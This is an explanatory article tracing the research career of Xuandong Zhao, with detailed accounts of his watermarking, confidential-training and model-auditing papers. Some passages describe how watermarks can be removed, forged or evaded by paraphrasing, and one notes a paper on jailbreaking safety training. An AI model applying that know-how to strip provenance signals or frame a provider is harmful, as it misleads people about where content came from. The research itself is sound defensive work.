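# Xuandong Zhao: Research Career from UC Santa Barbara to UC Berkeley

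## Education and first research, 2015 to 2022

Xuandong Zhao is a computer scientist who works on the safety of language models, especially watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in generated content that the holder of a secret key can detect. He studied at Zhejiang University in China, received his PhD from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2024, and then joined Dawn Song's group at UC Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher. His profile at MATS, an AI safety training programme, lists his focus as "Responsible and Reliable Generative AI".

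A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into the probabilities used to choose the token. Several of Zhao's later watermarks adjust the logits slightly so that certain tokens appear more often than they would by chance. The difference is too small for a reader to notice but large enough for a statistical test to detect. His first paper on safety dealt instead with training and what a model retains from its training data. It used ideas from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a trained model reveals.

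### Zhejiang University and graph networks

Zhao entered Zhejiang University in September 2015 and finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in June 2019. According to the May 2023 version of his homepage, he had a grade average of 3.96 out of 4.00 and won China's National Scholarship in 2016 (which he puts at the top 0.2 percent nationwide), the Alibaba-Zhejiang News Scholarship in 2018 and the He Zhijun Scholarship in 2019. He describes the He Zhijun Scholarship as the highest honour in the university's computer science department.

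Zhao had three research mentors as an undergraduate: Xi Li, who taught at Zhejiang, and Quanzheng Li and Xiang Li, who worked in the radiology department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Empowering Responsible Use of Large Language Models* (2024), he credits them with introducing him to AI and supporting his plan to do a PhD overseas. According to Stackforce's recruiting profile, *Xuandong Zhao*, he was a research assistant at Harvard Medical School from August 2018 to March 2019.

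The Boston work produced two papers on PET scans, three-dimensional images that show how the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Both replace the usual image grid with a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted edges.

The first study, *Multi-size Computer-aided Diagnosis of Positron Emission Tomography Images Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, was a 2019 conference paper on lung cancer, with Zhao and Xiang Li as joint first authors. Standard convolutional networks need images of one size, but the tumour regions in the study's 135 patients ranged from 140 to 25,296 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The researchers treated each voxel as a node in a graph, connected it most strongly to nearby voxels of similar brightness, and had the network combine each node's features with those of the nodes around it. The network then ranked the nodes and kept a fixed number, so the final classifier received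 an input of the same length for every tumour. It distinguished early-stage from late-stage cancer with an accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.711 for a 3D convolutional network on padded images and 0.821 for an older kind of model that used measurements of texture and shape. Each of the ten runs had only 35 test patients, so the difference between 0.837 and 0.821 is too small to be reliable.

Zhao next worked on brain scans, as fourth author on *Predicting Alzheimer's Disease by Hierarchical Graph Convolution from Positron Emission Tomography Imaging* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2019). The study used scans of 227 people with mild cognitive impairment and 100 healthy controls. The researchers averaged the signal within each of 120 brain regions and linked regions whose signals rose and fell together across the group. Their graph network separated patients from controls with 93 percent accuracy,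 compared with 95 percent for a much larger image network that had first trained on everyday photographs. On the harder task of distinguishing early impairment, late impairment and healthy controls, the graph network scored 77 percent and the image network 65 percent. When the researchers replaced the inferred links with random ones, the graph network's accuracy fell to 86 percent on the first task and 64 percent on the second, which is decent evidence that the inferred links carried real information.

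Zhao also worked on graphs during an internship at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, from April to August 2019 according to Stackforce. *A Multi-Semantic Metapath Model for Large Scale Heterogeneous Network Representation Learning* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the shopping app Taobao. Zhao's coauthors included three Alibaba researchers and Xi Li. The network's nodes are users, items and videos, connected by six kinds of relation. The method learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for each node, so that nodes with similar lists are likely to be linked. It gets its training examples from random walks that follow set patterns, such as from a user to a video the user watched and then to a related item. These patterns help when one type of node vastly outnumbers the others. On a network of 6.9 million nodes, the method scored 0.746 at predicting links, where guessing gives 0.5, compared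 with 0.719 for the only earlier method the researchers ran at that size.

### Two advisers at Santa Barbara

Zhao began his PhD in September 2019 with a Chancellor's Fellowship from UC Santa Barbara. His advisers were Yu-Xiang Wang, a computer scientist and statistician, and Lei Li, who works on language processing. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Zhao recalls that he had trouble with theoretical research early on and that Wang's patience got him past it. He writes that Wang had high standards and was meticulous about mathematical rigour, and that Li had a sharp instinct for which problems mattered. Li also pushed him to write and speak about his work, and stayed up with students before conference deadlines. Zhao writes that the two trained him to think "both theoretically and empirically", and his early papers fit that description.

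The first is pure statistics. In *An Optimal Reduction of TV-Denoising to Adaptive Online Learning*, Baby, Zhao and Wang (2021) studied how to recover a signal from n noisy samples when its total variation, the sum of the sizes of its jumps between consecutive points, is at most C. They connected this problem to online learning, in which a program must predict each value before seeing it. Their algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps and does not need C as an input. Its squared error grows roughly as n^(1/3) · C^(2/3), close to the best that any method can guarantee.

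Zhao's first paper with Li came out of Microsoft, where Zhao interned in the summers of 2021 and 2022 under Zhiguo Yu and Ming Wu. In *Compressing Sentence Representation for Semantic Retrieval via Homomorphic Projective Distillation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022) shrank the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare sentences. They used model distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to make a small model imitate a large one. With 128 numbers per sentence instead of 1,024, search ran 8.2 times faster and took an eighth of the memory, but accuracy fell from 0.670 to 0.613 on a measure of how high the right answer ranks. In the second summer, Zhao worked on getting a language model to do new tasks without any labelled examples. In *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners*, Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) improved on the best earlier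 method of that kind by 12.8 percentage points in text classification.

### Confidentially Redacted Training

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) was Zhao's first paper with both advisers and his first on safety. It addresses the known problem that language models memorise some of their training text, so an outsider can sometimes recover names, addresses or identity numbers word for word just by querying the model.

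The two obvious remedies both had drawbacks. One is to train the whole model under differential privacy, which hides whether any given record was in the data at all. This protects more than necessary. Most of an email is not secret, and if someone types a social security number into a chat, only the number needs to be hidden, not the fact that someone typed one. It also tends to make the model worse. The other remedy is to redact the secrets before training, but nobody can do this by hand for a huge corpus, and automatic filters miss things.

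So Zhao and colleagues defined a narrower goal, which they called confidentiality. Take a dataset D that contains a secret, and a copy D′ in which a blank mask stands in place of the secret. A training procedure A, which involves some randomness, keeps the secret confidential if its results on the two datasets are nearly impossible to tell apart. Formally, for every set S of possible trained models,

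Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller the two numbers ε and δ, the stronger the protection; at zero, the model carries no trace of what stood behind the mask. Differential privacy uses the same inequality but demands it for the addition or removal of any record whatever. It therefore implies confidentiality, while the reverse fails: a perfect redactor achieves ε = 0 here and offers no differential privacy at all, since the rest of each record is still there to be learned.

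Their method, Confidentially Redacted Training (CRT), first cleans the data. It masks every copy of a sentence after the first, and then a filter masks anything it classifies as secret. A second, much stricter filter then flags more sentences. These go into a private set, along with every sentence that already contains a mask, and the rest form the public set. Training alternates between the two sets. It uses ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model step by step to fit its data, on the public set. For the private set it uses DP-SGD, a version that caps each example's influence and adds random noise to the updates.

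The method adds noise even when training on sentences whose secrets have already been masked, because the definition compares the real run with one on masked data. If masked sentences went to ordinary training, a secret that the first filter missed would get noisy training in the real run, while its masked version would get ordinary training in the other. That difference would reveal the secret.

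The guarantee assumes that the suspicious filter catches everything the first filter missed. A secret that the first filter masked then has ε = 0, and a secret it missed still has the ε of the noisy training. For a group of secrets, the ε's of the missed ones add up. Removing duplicates lowers this total because twenty copies of one number then count only once.

A further result explains why a merely decent filter is worth having. Let an attacker know only the distribution from which a secret comes, and let the first filter miss a share γ of such secrets. With probability 1 − γ the filter masks the secret, the two datasets become identical, and so do the distributions of trained models. Only in the remaining share of cases is there any difference to detect. Working this through, Zhao and colleagues proved that ε falls to

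log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)),

or roughly γε when ε is small. A filter that finds nine secrets in ten thus makes the guarantee about ten times stronger. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.1 they report a new value of 0.12. The formula by itself gives 0.16, but it also shrinks δ tenfold, and they hold δ at 0.00008 before and after; trading the spare δ for a lower ε probably makes up the difference. The improvement is an average over secrets, however. A person whose number the filter happened to miss gets the original ε and nothing better.

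Even so, that person is better off than under selective differential privacy, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021. That method adds noise only where a filter has flagged a token, so a secret the filter misses has no protection. With a perfect filter, the noise would be unnecessary because masking alone would be enough.

The experiments used two sets of dialogues. MultiWOZ 2.2 has over 10,000 conversations by crowdworkers, and CustomerSim has 10,000 simulated customer-service exchanges containing many invented names, addresses and tracking numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained a small recurrent network and a six-layer version of GPT-2 on each set, then attacked the trained models in two ways.

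For the first attack, they planted ten sentences that read "My ID is" followed by a random six-digit number, repeating each sentence twenty times, and checked how highly the trained model ranked the true number among all million candidates. On their scale, a number ranked first scores 19.93. Models trained with CRT scored close to 0, even when the filter missed half of the secrets. Ordinary training on redacted text was safe with a perfect filter, but its score rose sharply as soon as the filter began to miss secrets, and selective differential privacy did no better. The test favors CRT in one respect, because deduplication should remove nineteen of the twenty copies before any noise is added.

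The second attack tried to tell 1,000 real secrets from 1,000 made-up ones by the probability the model assigned to each. Against CRT, the attacker did about as well as random guessing. Against the other two methods, its accuracy rose with the filter's miss rate, and at some miss rates it rose further when the attacker could pool twenty sentences at a time. The GPT-2 model trained with CRT still predicted unseen text almost as well as one trained with no protection.

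The weakest part of the guarantee is the suspicious filter, because the share of secrets it misses adds directly to δ. A miss rate of even one percent would make δ far larger than the 0.00008 in the paper. Zhao and colleagues put the filter's catch rate at 100 percent based on 200 examples they labelled by hand, which is weak evidence for a figure that has to be almost exactly right. They also offer the option of treating every sentence as private and using noisy training throughout. The guarantee then no longer depends on this filter, but the model loses the benefit of noise-free training on the public text.

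NAACL 2022, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for oral presentation. Two years later, the paper became the sixth chapter of Zhao's dissertation, after four chapters on watermarks.

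## Doctoral work on watermarking language models, 2022 to 2024

Zhao designed his first watermarks to expose copied models. When a company sells access to a model, a customer can use model distillation to train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers without permission. Zhao's dissertation cites a Stanford group that reported distilling ChatGPT for $600 in fees. A company cannot easily prevent such copying because the copier's queries look like anyone else's, so Zhao and his advisers tried to give the owner a way to prove the theft afterwards.

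### Watermarks that survive copying

In *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) worked with models that sort text into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A secret key assigns each input a number g between 0 and 1. The owner picks one class and replaces the model's probability p for that class with

(p + ε(1 + cos(f·g))) / (1 + 2ε),

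where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 ends up somewhere between 0.64 and 0.93, depending on g. Without the key, this looks like ordinary variation in the model's confidence. A model trained on the answers picks up the wave along with the task. To test a suspect, the owner queries it, lines up its probabilities by g and looks for a peak at frequency f.

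On four tasks, the test ranked every copied model above every independently trained one, even when the copier had seen only labels, not probabilities. A method adapted from image models did so on two of the four. Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage to accuracy when there are two classes and the customer receives probabilities. In that case, the watermark can change the predicted class only where p was within ε of one half.

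Ginsew, short for "generative invisible sequence watermarking", extended the idea to models that write text. In *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, Zhao, Wang and Li (2023) split the vocabulary at random into two halves and made the total probability of one half follow the wave. They tested it on translation and on writing endings for short stories. Earlier watermarks for text generators swapped synonyms, so a thief could remove them by swapping synonyms at random. Against that attack, Ginsew scored 87 to 93 out of 100 at ranking copied models above models that weren't copies, 19 to 29 points higher than the best earlier method.

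Ginsew's signal was clear when at least half of the copier's training data came from the protected model, and it faded below that. Very small copies often failed to learn it. The standard test needs the suspect model's probabilities, which a rival has no reason to reveal, although the researchers found a weaker signal in text alone. All the experiments used small models from before 2023, so they are only indirect evidence about copies of today's systems.

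### Unigram-Watermark

The best-known text watermark of early 2023, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, was designed to identify text that a model has written. It divides the vocabulary in two and makes the model favour a green list of tokens, which changes at every step depending on the previous token. In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) simplified this with Unigram-Watermark, which uses one fixed green list throughout. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024.

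The program uses the key to pick a random fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list. Before choosing each token, it adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ. This factor is about 7.4 at δ = 2, the value in the main experiments, and would raise a combined green probability of 0.5 to 0.88. But if a red token had a probability of 0.99, the model still picks it 93 percent of the time. So the watermark is strong in free prose but weak where only one continuation makes sense.

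The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of a text and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would give. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count if each token's colour were random and independent. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text has 140, z is about 5.7.

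That falls just short of the default threshold of 6.0. It would be overwhelming evidence if the tosses were independent, but with a fixed list they are not. If "the" happens to be green, every "the" in a human essay adds to the count. One unwatermarked sample in the paper scored −2.4, presumably because several of its common words were red. The researchers' guarantee against false alarms therefore gets weaker as a text gets more repetitive. They also offer a detector that counts each distinct token once. Its guarantee has fewer caveats, but in one test with a 13-billion-parameter model it caught 68 percent of paraphrased texts, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary detector.

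If someone who knows the green list replaces twenty green tokens in the example with red ones, the count drops to 120 and z to about 2.8. Under the earlier scheme, each token's colour depends on the token before it, so one substitution can affect two positions. Twenty well-placed substitutions can turn forty green positions red, which lowers the count to 100 and z to 0. This is why Zhao and colleagues describe their watermark as twice as robust to edits.

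They also proved a general bound that covers insertions and deletions. The loss in z is at most roughly proportional to the number of edits divided by √T, while z grows with √T, so an attacker has to change a fixed share of the text, whatever its length. The constant in the printed bound looks too small. It allows a loss of about 1.8 in the example above, where direct counting gives 2.8, apparently because the formula leaves out the √(γ(1 − γ)) in the denominator of z. This does not affect how the bound scales with length.

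The experiments used GPT2-XL, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which were already small models by 2023 standards. The prompts came from Wikipedia passages and Reddit questions. On texts of 200 tokens, with a threshold of 6.0, the detector caught 94 to 100 percent of watermarked texts and produced no false alarms. Crowdworkers rated watermarked text 3.665 out of 5 on average, and unwatermarked text 3.660.

The researchers then had other programs rewrite the LLaMA-7B texts. They used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, at two settings, and BART, a summariser. The table gives the percentage of rewritten texts that each watermark's detector still caught while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human texts.

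| Rewritten by | Wikipedia: Unigram | Wikipedia: earlier scheme | Reddit: Unigram | Reddit: earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.6 | 56.5 | 44.2 | 32.7 |
| DIPPER, milder | 72.9 | 38.6 | 63.9 | 37.2 |
| DIPPER, more varied | 77.7 | 49.0 | 69.3 | 43.2 |
| BART | 59.0 | 34.2 | 65.6 | 45.7 |

Unigram-Watermark did better in every case, but more than half of the Reddit answers went undetected after ChatGPT paraphrased them once. The proof does not help here because its guarantee depends on the number of edits, and a paraphraser can change most of the words while keeping the meaning. Zhao and colleagues state that they make no theoretical claim about paraphrasing.

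A fixed list is easier to infer than one that changes, because someone who collects enough watermarked text can look for words that turn up too often. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue for robustness. In their simulations, an attacker's guesses at the list contained many errors, and detection worked fairly well even against an attacker who knew the whole list. The attack also made the writing much worse. They add that the owner can replace the list from time to time.

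The reply was reasonable in 2023, but it assumes an attacker who swaps synonyms mechanically. A current model could make the same substitutions without making the prose worse. The simulations also do not cover forgery, in which someone who has learned the list writes text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model.

### Permute-and-Flip

A green-list bonus makes the model choose some tokens it would not otherwise have chosen. In *Permute-and-Flip*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) instead hid the signal in the random draw, without changing the probabilities. They also changed the decoder, the rule that uses logits to choose a token. The usual decoder converts the logits into probabilities with the standard softmax formula, then draws a token according to those probabilities.

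Permute-and-Flip shuffles the vocabulary, then tosses a biased coin for each token in that order and outputs the first one accepted. At the usual temperature of 1, the chance of accepting a token is e raised to the power of (its logit minus the highest logit), so the top token is always accepted if the procedure reaches it.

If two tokens have softmax probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the less likely token's coin comes up heads half the time. The more likely token is always chosen if it comes first in the shuffle. If the less likely one comes first, it is chosen half the time. Its total chance is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the more likely token's is 3/4. The same procedure would give the softmax probabilities if the program drew again at random from all the tokens after each failed toss. Permute-and-Flip instead removes tokens that fail, which favours the most likely one.

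Permute-and-Flip achieves this gain without losing stability. If no logit changes by more than a small amount s, no token's log-probability changes by more than 2s under either decoder. For the same stability, Permute-and-Flip never gives a lower average logit than softmax, and in some cases its shortfall from the best token is only half as large. It is also optimal in the sense that any equally stable decoder with a higher average logit on one set of logits must have a lower average on another. Ryan McKenna and Daniel Sheldon proved these results in 2020 in work on differential privacy. Zhao and colleagues, who credit them fully, contributed the application to language models and the watermark.

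The watermark relies on another known result, that Permute-and-Flip is equivalent to adding random noise from an exponential distribution to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. Zhao and colleagues replaced the noise with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. To anyone without the key, the output is indistinguishable in practice from ordinary Permute-and-Flip text. A detector with the key can recompute the noise and add up the values for the tokens in the text. These values average 1 per token in unrelated text and more in watermarked text, because tokens with high noise were more likely to be chosen. In the two-token example the average is about 1.42, so 200 such tokens would score about 285 instead of 200, which is six standard deviations above the average for unrelated text. If the model has only one plausible token at each step, the average stays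 at 1 and the watermark can't be detected.

If no short run of tokens repeats, the exact distribution of the score for unrelated text is known, so the owner can set the false-alarm rate precisely. This is less simple with Unigram-Watermark. However, the noise depends on the preceding tokens, so editing one word also disturbs the score of the words after it.

In tests with Llama-2-7B on web text, the new watermark detected 98.4 percent of watermarked texts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, about the same as the Kirchenbauer scheme and an earlier noise-based watermark by Scott Aaronson. Its text had a perplexity of 8.3, compared with 16.6 for the Kirchenbauer scheme and 11.4 for Aaronson's. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Zhao and colleagues treat a lower value as better, but this is only partly right, because always choosing the most likely token gave a perplexity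 of 1.1 in the same experiment and produced badly repetitive text.

The results for the chat version of Llama-2 matter more for present-day use. Its word choices were less random when it answered questions, and the detection rate fell to 81 percent for the new watermark, 86 percent for Aaronson's and 60 percent for Kirchenbauer's.

Some products have since adopted text watermarking. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that it had added a watermark called SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbot. Like Permute-and-Flip, it uses a secret key to steer the random choice of tokens. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough from a model's outputs to forge or remove several leading watermarks. This supported part of the objection to fixed lists and extended it to changing ones. A text watermark is therefore useful for identifying unaltered output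 from a cooperating company's model, but much less useful against someone who wants to hide where a text came from.

### Attacks on watermarks and safeguards

Zhao had already reached a harsher conclusion about images in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proved that an attacker can remove a watermark too faint to see while keeping the image close to the original. After the attack, any possible detector must either miss many marked images or flag many clean ones. The less a watermark changes the image, the more vulnerable it is to this attack.

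The finding was important because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to watermark their AI-generated images, and governments were calling for ways to identify such images. Zhao and colleagues recommended moving to semantic watermarks, which may change what the picture shows as long as it still looks similar. One of these, Tree-Ring, withstood their attack, though they did not consider it a perfect solution. Invisible watermarks still have some use despite the proof. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), which cites it, current image watermarks survive recompression, format conversion and other ordinary editing. Zhao later worked on image watermarks that are undetectable without the key.

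*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, a January 2024 paper, showed that attackers could get around the safety training of large models. ML Anthology's *Zhao, Xuandong* page lists it at a workshop that year, and ICML accepted it in 2025.

### Google, peer reviews and the dissertation

Zhao also interned at Google before he finished his PhD. In his dissertation, he thanks Sai Teja Peddinti, Benoit Seguin and Nina Taft for mentoring him there.

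He was also sixth of twelve authors on *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), a study led from James Zou's group at Stanford. It examined how much of the peer review text at AI conferences came from ChatGPT. This text could not be assumed to have a watermark, because a watermark is present only if the model's owner adds it. The study estimated a single share for each conference rather than judging individual reviews, which detectors do unreliably.

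They collected reviews from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model write reviews of papers from the same period. They measured how often each adjective appeared in the two sets. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.4 percent of sentences in a new conference's reviews, the best guess is that AI wrote a tenth of them. They combined the evidence from all non-technical adjectives and chose the share of AI text that best explained the whole collection. On test mixtures with a known share of AI text, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

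The estimated share was 6.5 percent of sentences at CoRL 2023 (a robotics conference), 9.1 percent at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6 percent at ICLR 2024 and 16.9 percent at EMNLP 2023 (a conference on language processing). For the three conferences with earlier data, the same method gave about 2 percent before ChatGPT's release, which is probably error. Reviews at *Nature* journals showed no significant rise. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those whose reviewers reported low confidence.

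Text that ChatGPT expanded from a reviewer's own notes counted almost fully toward these estimates, while using it to correct grammar barely changed them. Liang and colleagues thought that such expansion could explain much of what they saw, so the figures do not mean that ChatGPT wrote a tenth of the reviews on its own. The estimates also describe late 2023, when far fewer people used such tools, and the adjectives that signaled AI writing were typical of the models of that time.

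Zhao completed his dissertation in June 2024. His advisers, Wang and Li, co-chaired the committee. The other members were Prabhanjan Ananth, his coauthor on Unigram-Watermark, and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley. The dissertation covers Unigram-Watermark, Permute-and-Flip, the two watermarks against model copying, and Confidentially Redacted Training. It lists sixteen papers, including *DE-COP*, on detecting copyrighted text in a model's training data, and *GumbelSoft*, on making text generated with Aaronson-style watermarks more varied.

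## The move to Dawn Song's group and further work on watermarks, 2024 to 2025

Zhao moved to UC Berkeley in June 2024, the month he finished his dissertation, according to Stackforce. He became a postdoctoral researcher under Dawn Song, a computer science professor known for work on computer security. Song had served on his dissertation committee. He still held the post in early 2026.

MATS lists him as part of both Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), which Song co-directs, and the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR). BAIR is much broader, and the announcement of its graduating PhD class listed fields ranging from robotics and computer vision to AI safety and health care (BAIR, 2026).

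### An undetectable image watermark

Zhao's first major result at Berkeley was a watermark for images. He shared lead authorship with Sam Gunn, who had recently invented the necessary cryptography with Miranda Christ of Columbia. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) set out to hide a signal whose effects no one could measure without the key. ML Anthology lists the paper at ICLR 2025.

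"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a service either watermarks all its images or none of them, and a program A has to work out which. A may request as many images as it has time for, and may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier results. It outputs 1 if it thinks the images have a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient program A and every positive number c,

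|Pr[A outputs 1 on watermarked images] − Pr[A outputs 1 on ordinary images]| ≤ O(n^(−c)),

where n is the number of random values that go into each image. In other words, A's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. This also settles the question of quality. If the watermark made images worse by any score that a computer can calculate efficiently, A could use that score to detect it.

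A green list fails this test because it makes some tokens more frequent, which anyone who collects enough text can notice. Some image watermarks fail it less obviously. Gaussian Shading, for example, leaves the distribution of any single image unchanged but starts every image from the same region of the space of possible noise. When Gunn and colleagues used it to generate many pictures of a rose breaking through ice, the rose was always in the same place.

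Their own method also works on the starting noise. These image generators, called diffusion models, start with a list of random numbers and remove noise step by step until a picture emerges. In the model they tested, the list has 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The watermark keeps the random sizes of the numbers but takes their signs from a pseudorandom error-correcting code. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that it survives some garbling, and a pseudorandom one also makes the result look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

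The key contains a secret list of small groups of positions, three to a group in most of the experiments, each with a target sign, plus or minus. The encoder picks signs so that multiplying the three signs in a group nearly always gives the target. At these settings, it also flips about 2 percent of the signs at random, which helps hide the pattern. Each sign is still positive half the time. The pattern shows up only in particular groups of three, out of more than 700 billion possible groups.

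To check an image, the key holder runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, which doesn't require the prompt. The detector then tests how many groups match their targets. With nearly 16,000 groups in the key, an unrelated image should match about half of them, with a standard deviation of 63. If a watermarked image has been edited so heavily that 30 percent of the signs in the estimate are wrong, about 53 percent of the groups would still match. That is about 450 more than chance, or seven standard deviations. The real detector does better than this count because it gives more weight to large numbers, whose signs are less likely to have flipped.

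Gunn and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1. One of their measures was FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images; lower is better. On prompts from Stable Diffusion users, unwatermarked images scored 63.5 and images with the new watermark 63.7, while Tree-Ring scored 68.7 and Gaussian Shading 69.9. The new watermark also preserved the variety among images made from one prompt (0.759, against 0.757 without a watermark and 0.650 for Gaussian Shading). They also trained a neural network to distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked images, using 7,500 of each. It learned to detect all the other watermarks perfectly, but on new images with theirs it was right only half the time.

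The detector caught every unaltered image at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. None of the ten kinds of removal attack pushed detection below 99 percent while keeping FID under 70. Heavy JPEG compression cut detection to 94 percent but left the picture visibly blurred. One of the attacks was the regeneration method from Zhao's 2023 paper, which had proved that faint watermarks are removable. That proof does not cover this watermark, because changing the starting noise changes what the picture shows. The signal can also carry a message, such as a user ID or a date. The researchers recovered 512 bits fairly reliably after attacks, and up to 2,500 from untouched images.

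The tested version of the watermark is easier to detect than its name suggests. The proof concerns what happens as n grows, and Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated adversary could detect the watermark at the settings they used. Groups of seven would hide it better but make it less robust, so they chose groups of three. They warn against using it where secrecy is critical. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found that such codes are less secure in practice than their designers had claimed, although image watermarks that use them may still be workable. This weakness is tolerable for a company that mainly wants to label its images without spoiling them.

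### A survey of the field

About six weeks after the image paper, Zhao was first author of *SoK*, a survey of more than 100 papers (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024). "SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security. His thirteen coauthors included Gunn, Christ and Song, his former advisers Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang, and the security researchers Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Somesh Jha. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences, accepted the survey for 2025.

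The survey lists six desirable properties of a watermark: output quality, few false alarms, robustness to editing, resistance to forgery, room for a message, and computational efficiency. Its definitions are stricter than those in much of the earlier work. For example, the limit on false alarms must hold for any fixed piece of content when the key is random. A detector that is accurate on average could still keep flagging one kind of writing, a problem Unigram-Watermark had with repetitive text.

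A watermark's robustness to edits conflicts with its resistance to forgery. If a detector tolerates small edits, someone can take a harmless watermarked answer, change a few words to make it offensive, and blame the company whose watermark it still carries. Zhao and colleagues recommend running two separate tests on the same watermark. A tolerant test would check whether AI probably produced the content, and a strict one would check whether the model produced those exact words. Only a positive result on the strict test would count as evidence against the company.

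The amount of randomness in the content also limits a watermark, as it did for Zhao's own text watermarks. Images have plenty of randomness and can hold long messages, but practical text watermarks usually hold only a few bits. It is also harder to make a text watermark both undetectable and robust. The first undetectable text watermark, by Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir, uses the opening of the response to hide the signal in the rest, and changing a single token in that opening destroys the signal. Pseudorandom codes solve this problem in theory, but at the time of the survey nobody had built a practical text watermark with them.

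Zhao and colleagues conclude that watermarking is "not a silver bullet" but can still do a lot of good. They compare it with detectors that look for signs of AI writing in unmarked text, which have no guaranteed limit on false alarms and get worse as models improve. OpenAI withdrew a detector of this kind because of low accuracy. They argue that even a fragile watermark is useful because most people won't try to remove it. For example, a company that wants to keep AI images out of its training data loses little if a few slip through. It is sensible to judge watermarks by such uses, which are much less demanding than stopping a determined propagandist.

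### Auditing paid services

A watermark helps a company recognise its own model's output, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects the company of using a cheaper model than the one billed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examined how such a customer could check.

Their main finding was that text alone is not enough to detect a substituted model reliably. Earlier classifiers told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, but they were right only 49 to 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a quantized copy, which stores the same model's numbers less precisely to save money. A statistical test that compares whole batches of answers did better on a large model, but lost its statistical power when the provider swapped only one request in five. The probabilities behind each token reveal more, but the customer needs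 a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not release these probabilities.

They considered secure hardware the strongest option. A special mode of the chip can certify which model is running, and in their test it reduced total output by less than 3 percent under heavy use. Text-only tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that, when 10 percent of requests were substituted, detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9 percent on services that made no substitutions. But those substitutions used a different model, which is easier to detect than a quantized copy. Secure hardware remains more dependable, but it works only if the provider agrees to install it.

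### Why companies hold back

Text watermarks need the provider's cooperation too, and few providers have given it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that incentives are the main obstacle. The first author, Yepeng Liu, was at UC Santa Barbara, and Song was a co-author.

They describe four barriers. The most important is competition, because if one company marks its text, users who dislike this can switch to another company or run an open model themselves. The second is control of the detector. A public detector helps attackers test their edits, while a private one raises questions about who gets access. The third is robustness, since paraphrasing or translation can defeat existing watermarks. Finally, the label "AI-generated" does not reflect the work of the person who wrote the prompt and revised the result, and it may be unfair to people who use a model to polish their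 English. The version published at a language-processing conference, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists the other three barriers but not robustness.

They propose using watermarks where whoever takes on the burden of watermarking also benefits from it. A developer could mark its model's text so it can later filter that text out of its training data. The detector would stay private, and occasional misses would do little harm. A user could also ask for a watermark in summaries of confidential documents so they can trace leaks.

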